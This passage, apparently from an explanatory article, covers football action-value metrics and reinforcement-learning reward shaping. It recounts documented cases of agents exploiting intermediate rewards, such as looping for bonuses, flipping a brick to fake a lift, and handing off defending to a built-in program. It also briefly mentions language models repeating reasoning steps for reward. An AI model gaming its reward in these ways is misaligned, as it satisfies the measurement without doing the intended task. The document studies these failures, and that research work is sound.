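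It fails if the tally includes only the positive changes:

| Sequence of completed passes | All changes | Positive changes only |
|---|---|---|
| A to B to C | 0.163 | 0.163 |
| A to B and back to A | 0 | 0.037 |
| The same exchange ten times | 0 | 0.37 |

After ten exchanges the ball is back in A, where the team has a 3.7 per cent chance of scoring, but the tally is 0.37, higher than the chance of scoring from any zone on the pitch. Four exchanges are enough to earn more credit than the pass from B to C. At the example's average completion rates the players would soon lose the ball, but they could keep going if the opponents left them alone.

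Analysts sometimes count only the actions that raise the chance of scoring. Musayev published an implementation of xT that does this for passes. Hudl, which sells match-analysis tools, describes xT as credit for moving the ball from a lower-value zone to a higher-value one. Counting only gains does little harm when analysts apply it to old matches in which no player was trying to raise the tally.

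Even when all changes are included, gains and losses cancel for the team but not for each player. If one defender always passes from A to B and a teammate always passes back, the first gains 0.037 per exchange and the second loses the same amount. The first player's rating rises although the team gains nothing. The same problem of sharing credit arises in teams of artificial agents.

### VAEP

In xT, a ball on the edge of the penalty area has the same value whether the attack is a fast break or has stalled in front of ten defenders. Decroos, Bransen and colleagues (2018), in *Actions Speak Louder than Goals*, included more of the context in a method they called VAEP, for Valuing Actions by Estimating Probabilities. They describe the state of the game by its last three actions: the type and result of each, where it started and ended, how far and how fast the ball moved, and the score at the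 time. One model estimates the chance that the team with the ball scores within the next ten actions, and another the chance that it concedes. Then

VAEP value = change in the chance of scoring − change in the chance of conceding

A risky pass that adds 0.02 to the chance of scoring and 0.03 to the chance of conceding is worth −0.01. Because the ten-action window continues after a loss of possession, VAEP can also credit tackles and clearing the ball somewhere harmless. Decroos and colleagues applied the method to 11,565 league games. The team in possession scored within ten actions in only 1.5 per cent of game states and conceded in 0.5 per cent.

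Their main illustration is Barcelona's last goal in a 3–0 win at Real Madrid in December 2017:

| Action | Chance of scoring afterwards | VAEP value |
|---|---|---|
| Busquets passes towards the right | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| Messi passes back to Busquets | 0.02 | −0.01 |
| Busquets plays a through ball to Messi | 0.03 | +0.01 |
| Messi dribbles past a defender into the box | 0.08 | +0.05 |
| Messi passes backwards, out of the crowd | 0.17 | +0.09 |
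| Vidal scores | goal | +0.83 |

The values add up to 0.97, one goal minus the 0.03 chance of scoring that Barcelona already had. Messi's first backward pass has a value of -0.01, which the next pass offsets. The second is valued more highly than the dribble before it, although it also took the ball away from the goal. A method based only on the ball's location would probably have given it a lower value.

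Vidal would have received −0.17 for missing. A player who scores 17 per cent of such chances averages zero, so over many shots VAEP rewards players who score more often than the model predicts, though over a few shots it mostly rewards luck.

### Expected possession value

VAEP and xT use event data, which human annotators compile by noting each action on the ball. Tracking data adds the positions of all 22 players and the ball, usually 10 to 25 times a second. Fernández, Bornn and Cervone (2021), in *A framework for the fine-grained evaluation of the instantaneous expected value*, used tracking data to estimate expected possession value (EPV). EPV is the average outcome expected from the present moment, where the outcome is 1 if the team in control of the ball scores the next goal, −1 if the opponents do, and 0 if the half ends first.

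To calculate it, they split the future by what the player on the ball might do:

EPV = P(pass) × value of passing + P(keep the ball) × value of keeping it + P(shot) × value of shooting

The value of passing is an average over every place the ball could go, on a grid of 104 by 68 locations. For each location, neural networks estimate how likely the player is to aim there, how likely the pass is to succeed, and what the possession would be worth after a success or a failure. A failed pass doesn't always get a negative value, since losing the ball in the opponents' corner may do no harm. In one situation that Fernández and colleagues work through, the parts combine to an EPV of 0.0239.

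Because the estimate updates with every frame, it can rise when a teammate runs into space, before anyone touches the ball. It can also credit defending that prevents an attack from starting. *Better Prevent than Tackle* (2025) extends EPV to defenders with graph neural networks, which represent the players as linked points. *What Happened Next?* also credits defenders, using event data to predict how much threat the opponents' next action would have had if a tackle or interception had not stopped it.

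### How far xT and VAEP agree

Van Roy and colleagues trained xT and VAEP on the English Premier League's 2017/18 season and used them to rate players in 2018/19. About two-thirds of the players in each model's top 25 were also in the other's, a similarity of 0.48 when measured as the names on both lists divided by the names on either. Both models ranked Chelsea's Eden Hazard first. Alexis Sánchez of Manchester United came 7th in xT and 106th in VAEP, in a season when he set up plenty of shots but took few good ones. Sergio Agüero, one of the league's best finishers, came 19th in VAEP and 109th in xT, which gives no credit for shots.

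| Correlation | xT | VAEP |
|---|---|---|
| With goals per 90 minutes | 0.26 | 0.41 |
| With assists per 90 minutes | 0.53 | 0.33 |
| Between ratings from two random halves of the data | 0.89 | 0.25 |

The correlations in the last row measure reliability. Goals weigh so heavily in VAEP that a difference of three can double or halve a defender's rating. When Van Roy and colleagues limited VAEP to passes, crosses and dribbles and ignored the risk of conceding, its correlation rose to 0.59, still well below xT's.

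A rating can be reliable and still be wrong. Players tend to do the same things in the same places, so a rating based on location will be consistent even if it always overlooks the same skills. xT, for example, gives most short dribbles inside the penalty area exactly zero credit because they stay within one zone. VAEP gives completed passes to the edge of the penalty area less credit than xT does, and Van Roy and colleagues could not tell which model was more accurate.

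xT and VAEP can differ widely on a single action. A blog post with the same title as the paper (Jesse, Tom and colleagues, 2019) analyses a long pass by Manchester City's Aymeric Laporte, whose receiver then set up a goal. In xT the pass raised the value of the state from 0.013 to 0.078, a gain of 0.065. The gain in VAEP was about five times as large, at 0.33, with the value rising from 0.037 to 0.368.

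Analysts have no measurement of an action's true value to settle such disagreements. Decroos and colleagues could only test the probabilities underlying the values they assigned, by checking how well those probabilities predicted goals. Another test is to publish a forecast and see whether it proves right. Their list of the best young players of 2017/18 included Mason Mount, then little known and on loan at a Dutch club, and Jonjoe Kenny of Everton. Four years later, Davis and colleagues counted Mount as a success and Kenny as a miss.

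### Average play, unseen work and causes

All these values describe what usually followed when past players were in a similar position. Fernández and colleagues state that they estimate the value of possession under an average policy, not the best one. The difference matters when someone uses the values to choose actions. In the three-zone example, B is worth 0.074 because players there shoot a fifth of the time. A team that always passed from B would raise B's value to 0.08 and A's to 0.04. But opponents who noticed could stop guarding against the shot and block the route to C, so that fewer than 40 per cent of passes got through. Past matches don't show how far that percentage would fall.

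Averages also don't adjust for the strength of a player's opponents or teammates. Decroos and colleagues point out that valuable actions come more easily in a weaker league or alongside strong teammates. Their top young player in the French, Dutch and Belgian leagues had a rating of 0.620 per 90 minutes, compared with 0.406 for the top young player in England and Spain. They attribute the gap to the weaker opposition.

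Players spend most of a match away from the ball, where estimates of an action's value are least reliable. *Action valuation of on- and off-ball soccer players* (2023) uses reinforcement learning to estimate the value of moving in each direction, including directions the player did not choose. In *Strategic Multi-Agent Learning for Interpretable Action Valuation of All Players in Football*, Ide, Someya and colleagues (2026) used tracking data from Japan's top division to test a model that values each player independently. The model rated running forward as the best choice in 99.21 per cent of the off-ball situations they evaluated, so a team that followed its ratings would have nobody in midfield.

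Ide and colleagues then treated each possession as a game among all 22 players, in which the value of a run depends on what the others do. The direction most often rated best now came first in only 17.63 per cent of situations. An even spread across the nine options, eight directions and standing still, would give each about 11 per cent. The new ratings are more varied and more plausible, but not necessarily correct. Ide and colleagues acknowledge that their model still represents defensive positioning poorly. *Does 3D Pose Improve Action Valuation in Football?* (2026) could check off-ball values only against the results that followed, and calls for an independent measure.

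The rating formula assigns the whole change in value after an action to whoever touched the ball, even though the action may not have caused all of it. A pass may fail because the passer mishit it or because a teammate made the wrong run. Davis and colleagues add that a player with many tackles may be covering for a teammate who is out of position, or may be a weak defender whom the opponents are targeting.

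Success rates are also subject to selection bias. If players try the pass from B to C only when they see a gap, the 40 per cent success rate describes passes through gaps. A player who takes that rate as advice to pass whether or not there is a gap will succeed less often.

### Players who chase a statistic

Football has a few stories of players improving their statistics without helping the team. Davies (2023), in *zabaletas law*, quotes Rory Smith's book *Expected Goals* on Pablo Zabaleta, a Manchester City defender whose teammates noticed that he sprinted across the field during lulls in play. The sprints raised his total distance and his count of high-intensity runs. Other players ran back and forth while their team took a corner. Tal Ben Haim, a central defender at Bolton and Chelsea, had a reputation for constant short passes to his defensive partner, which kept his pass completion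 rate high. His passing resembles the exchange between A and B, with completed passes as the tally.

Basketball is a better-documented case. When a quarter is about to end, a player far from the basket can throw the ball at it. theScore reports that players in the National Basketball Association (NBA) made about 4 per cent of such shots in the 2024/25 season. At three points each, the shots were worth about 0.12 points per attempt, and the team risks almost nothing by trying one because time is running out. But a miss lowers the player's shooting percentage, and CBS Sports (2025) notes that some contracts pay bonuses for that percentage. Many players therefore avoided the shot, according to an Associated Press story in the Lethbridge Herald (2025).

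In September 2025 the league changed the statistic so that some long shots count as attempts by the team instead of the player. The rule covers shots from at least 36 feet in the last three seconds of any of the first three quarters, on plays that began in the team's own half. One critic quoted by CBS Sports complained that players would still get credit for the shots they made. That would make this another statistic that counts only successes, but the time limit gives players too few chances at the shot to build up a rating with it.

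There is little evidence beyond these cases. The football stories are second-hand, and the basketball shots that players declined to take are hard to count. The cases also involve only simple counts and percentages. There seems to be no well-documented case of a player or club trying to raise an xT, VAEP or EPV rating for its own sake, perhaps because these ratings are harder to manipulate, or because few players know their own rating or have pay that depends on it.

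### Describing a player and training one

A player who learns of a poor rating still considers the coach, teammates and the result of the match. Fernández and colleagues expect coaches to use EPV to find moments when a player took a hopeless shot instead of a better pass, and to review them with that player. Coaches can ignore any EPV figure that looks absurd.

An agent trained on the number has no such check, so it learns from a fault in the model as readily as from good play. It also matters whether the agent is rewarded for the change in value or for the value itself. If it received zone C's value of 0.20 for every touch there, it would do best to keep touching the ball in that zone and never shoot.

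The values themselves can also be faulty. Davis and colleagues searched an xG model for the shots from outside the penalty area that it rated most likely to score. Many were in front of the goal, as expected, but others were beside the corner flags, where scoring is very difficult. In the data, 8 of the 11 shots from the five-metre square at the corner had gone in, probably because annotators recorded a ball from there as a shot only when it led to a goal or a save, and otherwise as a pass or cross. The same search found that a VAEP model's estimated chance of scoring jumped about 27 minutes into the first half when only the clock had changed.

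If an expected goals (xG) model overestimates the chance of scoring from near the corner flag, the error hardly affects any player's season rating, because players rarely shoot from there. But an agent rewarded for the xG of its shots could learn to carry the ball to the corner flag and shoot. If the model were frozen, the agent's misses would never correct the estimate.

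## Cases in which game and robot agents exploited intermediate rewards

Real agents have exploited faulty intermediate rewards, much as the imaginary player does at the corner flag. The best-known cases date from 1998 to 2023 and involve agents that learned a single task from scratch, mostly in simulation. The same mistakes still occur. The Crafter agent that walked into lava in 2026, for example, was responding to small rewards and penalties for health.

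The cases can't show how often shaping fails. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) collected about 60 examples of reward hacking and similar behaviour from earlier lists and other researchers. People contribute an example because it is striking, and nobody keeps a list of shaped rewards that worked. Retelling has also changed several cases, sometimes in ways that hide what went wrong.

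### Paying for progress without charging for retreat

In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal, which *Path Following and Stabilisation of a Bicycle Model* (2024) puts 1,000 metres away. In the first experiments, the agent earned reward for riding towards the goal and lost nothing for riding away. It rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point.

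Randløv and Alstrøm's description of the circles includes no scores, but the distances show how the bicycle could keep earning reward without reaching the goal. It never got more than about 50 metres closer to the goal than its starting point, so it always had at least 950 metres to go. Yet each lap took it 40 to 100 metres towards the goal and then back again. If the reward had been proportional to the metres gained, 10 to 25 laps would have earned as much as riding the whole way.

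The failure happened early in the work, and Randløv and Alstrøm later solved the task. According to *Path Following and Stabilisation of a Bicycle Model*, later agents reached the target without any shaping.

Some retellings change the circles to tiny ones. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) change the reward, giving the agent a bonus for balancing. The agent may then ride in circles because turning towards the goal risks a fall. That would be a different fault, and penalizing the agent for moving away from the goal would not fix it.

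Klassen's lecture slides (2016) quote the original passage beside a small example similar to the corridor, where the agent paced back and forth to collect its bonus. The slides present *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999), whose central theorem explains why a matching penalty for stepping back removes the loop.

In *Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice*, Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues reproduced the fault on a 20-by-20 grid. The agent started in the top left corner, the goal was in the bottom right, and every move right or down earned an extra reward of 1. Across 50 runs of 100 episodes each, the agent got worse at reaching the goal as training went on, because it learned to collect the bonus in a loop. With the experiment's discount factor of 0.99, the reward for reaching the goal would have to be about 49 or more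 for entering it to be worth more than moving back and forth beside it.

A similar bonus did less harm in a second task, where the agent had to keep a pole upright on a moving cart for as long as possible. The agent got the bonus for moving the cart towards the side where the pole was leaning. An agent that repeatedly lets the pole lean and then corrects it is still doing roughly what the designers wanted. But an agent gets no bonus for holding the pole perfectly upright. Harutyunyan and colleagues point out that the steadiest policy is therefore no longer the best one under the shaped reward.

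### Collecting the same reward again and again

In the video game CoastRunners, players race boats around a course but score points by hitting targets along the route. OpenAI trained an agent on the score, assuming that a high score would go with finishing the race. *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (OpenAI, 2016) reports that the agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets, timing its movement to hit them just as they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track. It still scored on average 20 per cent higher than human players, and higher than is possible by completing the course normally.

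Krakovna and colleagues describe the targets as a shaping reward that changed the best policy. OpenAI, however, writes that the agent scored by hitting targets and mentions no reward for finishing. If finishing had earned a reward, the designers could have lowered the reward for targets until finishing was worth more. Without one, lowering the reward for targets would still have given the agent no reason to leave the lagoon. OpenAI's suggested remedies were ways to get a better objective, such as having the agent imitate people, nearly all of whom would try to finish, or having people rate its runs.

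The AI Incident Database has since listed the case as *Incident 65*, alleging that OpenAI "developed and deployed an AI system, which harmed OpenAI". The system was an experimental agent playing a video game, and OpenAI itself called the behaviour harmless and amusing.

David Andre and Astro Teller rewarded a soccer-playing robot for touching the ball, because possession matters in soccer. The robot learned to stay beside the ball and vibrate, touching it as often as possible. Ng, Harada and Russell heard this anecdote from Andre and Teller and give no figures, so their account doesn't show how much reward the robot gained or how many goals it gave up.

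Here the designers did want goals, but the rewards for touching the ball could add up to more than the reward for scoring. If a touch earned a hundredth as much as a goal and the robot managed ten touches a second, ten seconds of vibrating against the ball would earn as much as a goal. Cutting the touch bonus to a tenth would raise that to 100 seconds, still well within a match. Limiting how often the robot can collect the bonus addresses the problem more directly. Language models rewarded for each step of their reasoning have similarly gained extra reward by repeating steps.

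### Satisfying the measurement in the wrong way

Agents can exploit some intermediate rewards the first time they collect them, by producing the measured result without doing what the designers intended. In *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated robot arm to pick up a Lego brick and stack it on another. They gave a reward of 1 for a finished stack and 0.25 for getting the first brick at least 3 centimetres above the table, which they believed was "only possible if the arm is holding the brick". But in one version they had calculated the height from the wrong point on the brick, and the agent collected the 0.25 reward by flipping the brick over.

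The paper doesn't identify the point. Krakovna and colleagues say it was the bottom face, which ends up on top when the brick is upside down. Their article also suggests that the agent earned more the higher it raised that face. In a reply beneath Krakovna's copy of the article on the forum LessWrong, one of the authors corrected this, saying that the bonus was a fixed amount for passing 3 centimetres. A reader had asked why the agent stopped at flipping the brick and didn't put it upside down on top of the other one, which would have raised the face further. With a fixed bonus, that harder manoeuvre would have earned no more.

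In *Exploring the RL problem*, a tutorial for Nvidia's robot simulator Isaac Sim available in 2025 and 2026, small wheeled robots learn to drive in a commanded direction. One version of the reward adds forward speed to a measure of how well the robot faces the right way, so a robot can earn reward for either one alone. The tutorial therefore recommends multiplying the two, which makes the reward zero if either is zero.

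The robots trained faster with the new reward, but when the command pointed behind them, they drove in reverse. The reward multiplied forward speed by alignment, and both were negative when they did this. A robot that reverses at a speed of 2 towards a point directly behind it earns −2 × −1 = 2, the same as if it had turned round and driven forwards. According to the tutorial, this may be acceptable. It would be a failure on a robot whose camera faces forwards.

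An intermediate reward can also penalize a harmless action. In 2023 Peter Whidden, a hobbyist, trained an agent to play the video game Pokémon Red and rewarded it for the total level of the creatures in its team. At one point the agent used a computer in one of the game's Pokémon Centers to put a creature into storage. This lowered the team's total level, so the agent lost a large amount of reward at once. It then avoided the Centers, although players need them to heal their teams.

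Whidden wanted a stronger collection of creatures, but the reward counted a stored creature as a lost one. This was not an exploit, because the agent collected no undeserved credit. Whidden changed the reward so that it no longer fell when the total did. Such a change is safe if the agent earns reward only for a new highest total. If every rise earned reward, the agent could keep earning it by storing and retrieving the same creature, the same fault as in the bicycle case.

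### Bonuses that compete with the goal

Popov and colleagues also describe an agent that picked up the brick properly but then did not stack it. Stacking requires the arm to lower the brick and let go, so the agent would lose the grasping reward before it began to receive the stacking reward.

Early in training, an agent could earn more by holding the brick in the air than by trying to stack it, even though a finished stack earned four times as much as the bonus. The rewards accumulated over an episode of 150 steps, which lasted 7.5 seconds. With 100 steps left, an agent could earn 25 by holding the brick, or nearly 100 by stacking it promptly. If a failed attempt loses the brick and earns nothing more, trying to stack is worthwhile only if it succeeds more than a quarter of the time, and an untrained agent's attempts almost never succeed.

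Comparisons between reward functions in the same study support this. Agents given only the final reward made no progress on the full task. When they were also rewarded for grasping, they learned to grasp, but slowly. Adding a reward for reaching the first brick made them learn to grasp much sooner, but they still didn't learn to stack. They learned to stack only when Popov and colleagues added rewards that changed smoothly with distance, including one that rose from 0.25 to 0.5 as the arm carried the brick towards its place on the other brick, so that continuing to move after the grasp could increase the reward.

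Popov and colleagues also trained agents without the bonuses. They began each practice episode at a random point in a successful run by a trained controller, so the agent sometimes started with the stack nearly finished. The final reward was then enough for every agent to learn the task within 1 million steps. The method needs a person or a controller that can already do at least part of the task, which is a considerable requirement, but it leaves no intermediate reward to exploit.

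### A reward that each stage pays only once

*Google Research Football* (Kurach, Raichuk and colleagues, 2019) introduces an intermediate reward that an agent can't collect in a loop. Its simulated football match lasts 3,000 steps. The basic reward is 1 for scoring a goal and −1 for conceding one, and an untrained team may play for a long time without scoring. The checkpoint reward divides the opponents' part of the pitch into ten regions by distance from the goal, and gives the team an extra 0.1 the first time in a match that it has the ball in each region.

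A team gets no further reward for carrying the ball out of a region and back in, though it isn't penalized for retreating. A team that scores from long range also receives any remaining reward from the ten regions, so it loses nothing by shooting early. Otherwise, the reward would have encouraged players to carry the ball through every region before shooting.

All ten checkpoints are worth as much as one goal. Ignoring discounting, any team that has scored ends with its goal difference plus 1, however it played. The remaining distortion affects teams that fail to score. A team that collects every checkpoint and loses 0–1 gets a total of 0, the same as a team that never enters the opponents' part of the pitch and draws 0–0. This is a real fault, but it is limited to one goal per match, whereas the bicycle and boat agents could keep collecting rewards for as long as the episode lasted.

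Kurach and colleagues compared the two rewards using PPO and two methods that gather experience from many copies of the game at once, IMPALA and Ape-X DQN. They measured performance by goal difference, which an agent can't raise by collecting checkpoints. The table shows the average goal difference per match over five training runs, first for the basic reward and then for the checkpoint reward.

| Method and length of training | Easy opponent | Medium opponent | Hard opponent |
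|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, 50 million steps | 0.09 → 8.71 | −0.84 → 1.11 | −1.39 → −0.75 |
| IMPALA, 500 million steps | 5.14 → 12.83 | −0.36 → 5.54 | −0.47 → 3.15 |
| Ape-X DQN, 500 million steps | 8.16 → 7.06 | 2.01 → 2.18 | 0.27 → 1.20 |

The checkpoints helped PPO and IMPALA a great deal, but made little difference to Ape-X DQN except against the hard opponent. After 20 million steps against the easy opponent, however, IMPALA's average was lower with checkpoints (−1.00) than without them (−0.01).

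The agents found a different shortcut in the same game. Kurach and colleagues had tried an action that let the agent switch between defenders, while the game's built-in program controlled the other players. Trained policies tended to use the switch to hand the defending back to that program. The researchers removed the action and left the reward unchanged.

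## When an added reward leaves the best behaviour unchanged

In 1999 Ng, Harada and Russell proved that one kind of added reward can never change which behaviour is best, unlike the one-sided bonus that sent the bicycle in circles. The designer gives every state s a number, its potential, written Φ(s). Each step then earns, on top of its ordinary reward,

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where s is the state before the step and s′ the state after it. Roughly, the agent gains when the potential rises and pays when it falls. The theorem states that, whatever potential the designer picks, the best policies with the added reward are exactly the best policies without it. The course notes *Reward Shaping* (2025) credit Porteus with a similar result in 1975.

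Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022) explain in *Calculus on MDPs* that the term "potential" comes from physics. A climber's gain in potential energy depends on the heights where the climb starts and ends, so a climber who returns to the starting point gains none.

### The corridor with and without a potential

Take the six-cell corridor again, now with γ = 0.99 and an exit worth 10. Suppose the designer pays 1 for each step closer to the exit and nothing for steps back. Walking straight out earns the bonus five times, with the exit's reward arriving on the fifth step:

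1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + 0.99³ + 0.99⁴ + 10 × 0.99⁴ ≈ 4.90 + 9.61 = 14.51

Stepping forward and back forever earns 1 on every other step:

1 + 0.99² + 0.99⁴ + … = 1 / (1 − 0.99²) ≈ 50.25

Pacing is worth more than three times as much as leaving.

Now let the potential be minus the distance to the exit, so it rises from −5 in the starting cell to 0 at the exit. For the first step forward, the agent receives an added reward of 0.99 × (−4) − (−5) = 1.04. For stepping back again, it receives 0.99 × (−5) − (−4) = −0.95. Even for bumping against the closed end, it receives a little, 0.99 × (−5) − (−5) = 0.05.

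| Behaviour from the starting cell | Exit reward only | Plus 1 per step closer | Plus the potential-based reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walk straight out | 9.61 | 14.51 | 14.61 |
| Pace back and forth forever | 0 | 50.25 | 5.00 |
| Stay at the closed end forever | 0 | 0 | 5.00 |

The potential adds exactly 5 to each return, so walking out remains better than standing still by 9.61. An agent that stands still forever collects 0.05 per step, but the discounted total is only 5, which it could have collected within five steps by walking out.

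### Why every policy gains the same amount

Call the states of a run s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on. The discounted shaping rewards add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The term γΦ(s₁) appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and so does every later term except the last. After N steps only the two ends remain:

γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀)

If the run never ends and the potentials stay within fixed bounds, the first part shrinks to zero. If the run ends in a state with potential 0, that part is zero as soon as it ends. Either way, shaping adds −Φ(s₀) to the return, which is 5 in the corridor. The agent can't change its starting state, so all policies keep their order. A shaped reward can therefore fall outside the result of Skalse and colleagues on hackable proxies, which concerns rewards that rank policies differently.

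A proof by way of individual actions gives more detail. A Q-value, Q(s, a), is the return an agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and then follows a given policy. For the best policy, Q-values satisfy

Q(s, a) = average of [r + γ max Q(s′, a′)]

where the maximum is over the next action a′ and the average is over whatever might happen after a. Klassen sets out the next move: subtract Φ(s) from both sides, and inside the brackets add γΦ(s′) and take it away again.

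Q(s, a) − Φ(s) = average of [r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max (Q(s′, a′) − Φ(s′))]

The terms r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) are the shaped reward, so Q − Φ satisfies the equation for the best Q-values in the shaped task. When γ is below 1, that equation has only one solution, which must be Q − Φ. Shaping therefore changes the Q-value of every action in a state by the same amount, −Φ(s), and the best action remains the best. In the corridor's first cell, shaping raises the Q-value of stepping forward from 9.61 to 14.61, and that of wasting one step before walking out from 9.51 to 14.51.

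The same shift holds for any fixed policy, so a nearly optimal policy in the shaped task is nearly optimal in the original one. Advantages don't change either, since they are differences between values in the same state.

Potential-based shaping does not fix a faulty outcome reward. In CoastRunners, circling the lagoon already scored more than finishing the race, and it would still score more whatever potential was used for shaping.

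### In what sense the form is necessary

Ng, Harada and Russell also proved a converse. If an added reward doesn't have the potential-based form, it changes the best policy for some combination of environment and outcome reward, though not necessarily for all. A designer who knows nothing about the environment therefore can't guarantee that any other kind of added reward will leave the best policy unchanged.

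A designer who knows the environment may be able to use other added rewards without changing the best behaviour. In the corridor, a reward of 1 for each step closer to the exit would be harmless if reaching the exit gave a reward of 50, because leaving would then yield a higher return than pacing, whichever cell the agent started from. But this depends on the exit's reward and the discount factor.

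The 1999 proof assumed that any action might lead from any state to any other, even across the map. Designers usually know more than that. Jenner and colleagues showed that the converse still holds under a much weaker condition: wherever a state has two possible successors, there could be separate actions leading to each. Someone who knows that an agent moves only between neighbouring cells, but not where the walls are, can still rely only on potentials. (Multiplying all rewards by the same positive number is also safe, but it adds no guidance.)

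### A potential is a first guess at value

Any potential leaves the best policy alone, but some help far more than others. Suppose the designer somehow knew the true value V of each state under the best policy and used it as the potential. The shaped reward would be

r + γV(s′) − V(s)

which is the temporal-difference error δ. In the corridor, the true values rise from 9.61 to 10 in the cell beside the exit, and the exit itself has value 0 because nothing follows it. Stepping out earns 10 + 0 − 10 = 0, and every other correct step also earns 0. A step back from the cell beside the exit earns 0.99 × 9.90 − 10, or about −0.20, immediately. The agent no longer has to wait for the end of the run to learn about a mistake, and could choose correctly by looking one step ahead.

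Schulman and colleagues interpret their advantage estimate as a form of reward shaping. They use the critic's value estimate as the potential and discount the shaped rewards by γλ instead of γ. The sum of these discounted rewards is exactly their formula.

The agent is still trying to learn the true values, so in practice designers must guess them. In one of the 1999 experiments, an agent crossed a grid, receiving a reward of −1 for each step, and its moves went in the intended direction only about 80 per cent of the time. The potential was minus the number of steps remaining, roughly estimated as the distance to the goal divided by 0.8. In a harder version, the agent had to pick up four flags in order, and each flag raised the potential by a fifth of the estimated length of the task. The state recorded which flags the agent had, so the agent couldn't collect credit for the same flag twice.

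*Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) makes the idea of a guess precise. The proof compares two Q-learning agents. Each keeps a table of Q-values and, after each step, moves one entry towards r + γ max Q(s′, a′). The shaped agent starts with all zeros and receives the shaping rewards. The unshaped agent receives no shaping rewards, but starts with Φ(s) in every entry for state s.

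In the corridor, the shaped agent's first step forward produces an error of 1.04, the shaping reward. The unshaped agent's Q-values start at −5 for the first cell and −4 for the next, so its error is 0 + 0.99 × (−4) − (−5), also 1.04, and both tables change by the same amount. If every update so far has matched in this way, the two tables still differ by exactly Φ(s), so the next errors match too. This difference is the same for every action in a state, so two agents that choose by comparing Q-values, as almost all the usual methods do, have the same chance of taking each action.

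Experience can therefore correct a mistaken potential, which is an error in estimated value, but not an ordinary mistaken bonus, which is an error in the reward itself.

However, the correction may be slow. Wiewiora warns that when Q-values start below their true level, the number of steps needed to first reach the goal may grow exponentially with the size of the task. He suggests that an agent that stores its Q-values in a table could skip shaping and use the potential as their starting values. This is harder with a neural network, whose outputs can't be set state by state, so shaping rewards remain useful there.

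### The potential where a run ends

The cancellation leaves γᴺΦ(s_N), which the agent can influence by choosing where to finish. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example with two exits. The first has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and the second has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. From a state with potential 0, the shaped return is 1,000γ for the first exit and 100 + 10γ for the second, so the agent prefers the first whenever γ is above about 0.10.

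The remedy is to set the potential to zero wherever a run ends, so that the last step removes any remaining credit. Grześ also applies this rule to runs cut off by a time limit. A state where one run ends can keep its usual potential in runs that pass through it.

The checkpoint reward in Google Research Football breaks this rule. Ignoring discounting, it is equivalent to a potential that rises by 0.1 for each region the team reaches, but the environment doesn't subtract the total when the match ends, so a losing team could finish with the same total reward as one that drew.

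Setting the final potential to zero can reward an agent for failing during training. Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, trained PPO agents to cross a small grid to a goal, past a line of lava that ended the run. Their potentials were negative everywhere except at the end, so stepping into the lava raised the potential to zero and earned a reward. Halfway to the goal, with a potential based on straight-line distance, stepping into the lava earned about +0.5, while the best step forward earned about +0.12.

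Dying was still never the best policy, because a run that reached the goal received the same total shaping reward plus the reward for the goal. But early in training, when the agent had not yet learned this, the straight-line potential led to more than twice as many deaths.

### Changing potentials, and advice about actions

A designer may want to improve the potential as training goes on. Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues (2020), in *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice*, describe the rule that Devlin and Kudenko published for this case in 2012:

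F = γΦ_new(s′) − Φ_old(s)

Here Φ_old is the potential of s when the agent arrived there, and Φ_new is the potential of s′ when the agent arrives there. Each state's potential then appears in the sum twice with the same value, so the terms still cancel. They would not cancel if the designer used the new potential for both states.

*Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) relies on this result to keep refining a potential throughout training. The proof does not establish how fast a potential can change before it disrupts learning. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) compares twelve families of adaptive methods and lists this question as unresolved.

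Some advice does not come from a potential. One example is "move right or down", which is advice about actions. In the 20-by-20 grid used by Harutyunyan and colleagues, following this advice earned an agent rewards for looping. They converted the advice into a potential for each pair of state and action, Φ(s, a), which the agent learned during training. They concluded that this would leave the best policy unchanged if the potential started at zero.

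Behboudian and colleagues found an error in that argument. Shaping with Φ(s, a) lowers each Q-value by the current Φ(s, a), which differs from one action to another, so it can change which action looks best. Starting the potential at zero doesn't prevent this once the potential has changed. The method's equations suggest that it fails because, once the agent has learned the potential, the converted reward equals the original advice on average and can mislead the agent just as the advice would.

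A test of this used a grid of four cells and an adviser who rewarded moves away from the goal. The agent never settled on the shortest route, even with more random exploration. Adding the current Φ(s, a) back to the Q-values before choosing an action fixed this, but then good advice no longer helped, and the agent was even slower than one without advice.

Their alternative leaves the reward unchanged. The agent learns separately how much approval each action leads to, and adds that figure to its Q-values when choosing what to do. The weight on the advice falls steadily to zero, so the final policy depends only on the real reward. Agents given good advice learned faster than unaided ones, both on the large grid and at balancing a pole. However, the researchers set how fast the weight fell based on how good the advice was. On the small grid, it reached zero after about 5 episodes for bad advice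 and 50 for good. Someone who doesn't know how good the advice is would have to guess how fast to reduce the weight.

### An unchanged optimum that training may not find

The theorem concerns which policies are best and puts no limit on how long an agent will take to find one. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) notes that a bad potential can slow learning without limit, for instance by steering exploration away from the useful part of the environment.

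Khabibullaev and Dandekar measured the effect of a potential in 160 training runs on two grid tasks, one with a lava barrier and one with an ordinary wall. Each barrier had a single gap. The agent saw only a patch of 7 by 7 or 5 by 5 cells, while the program that calculated the potential used the whole map.

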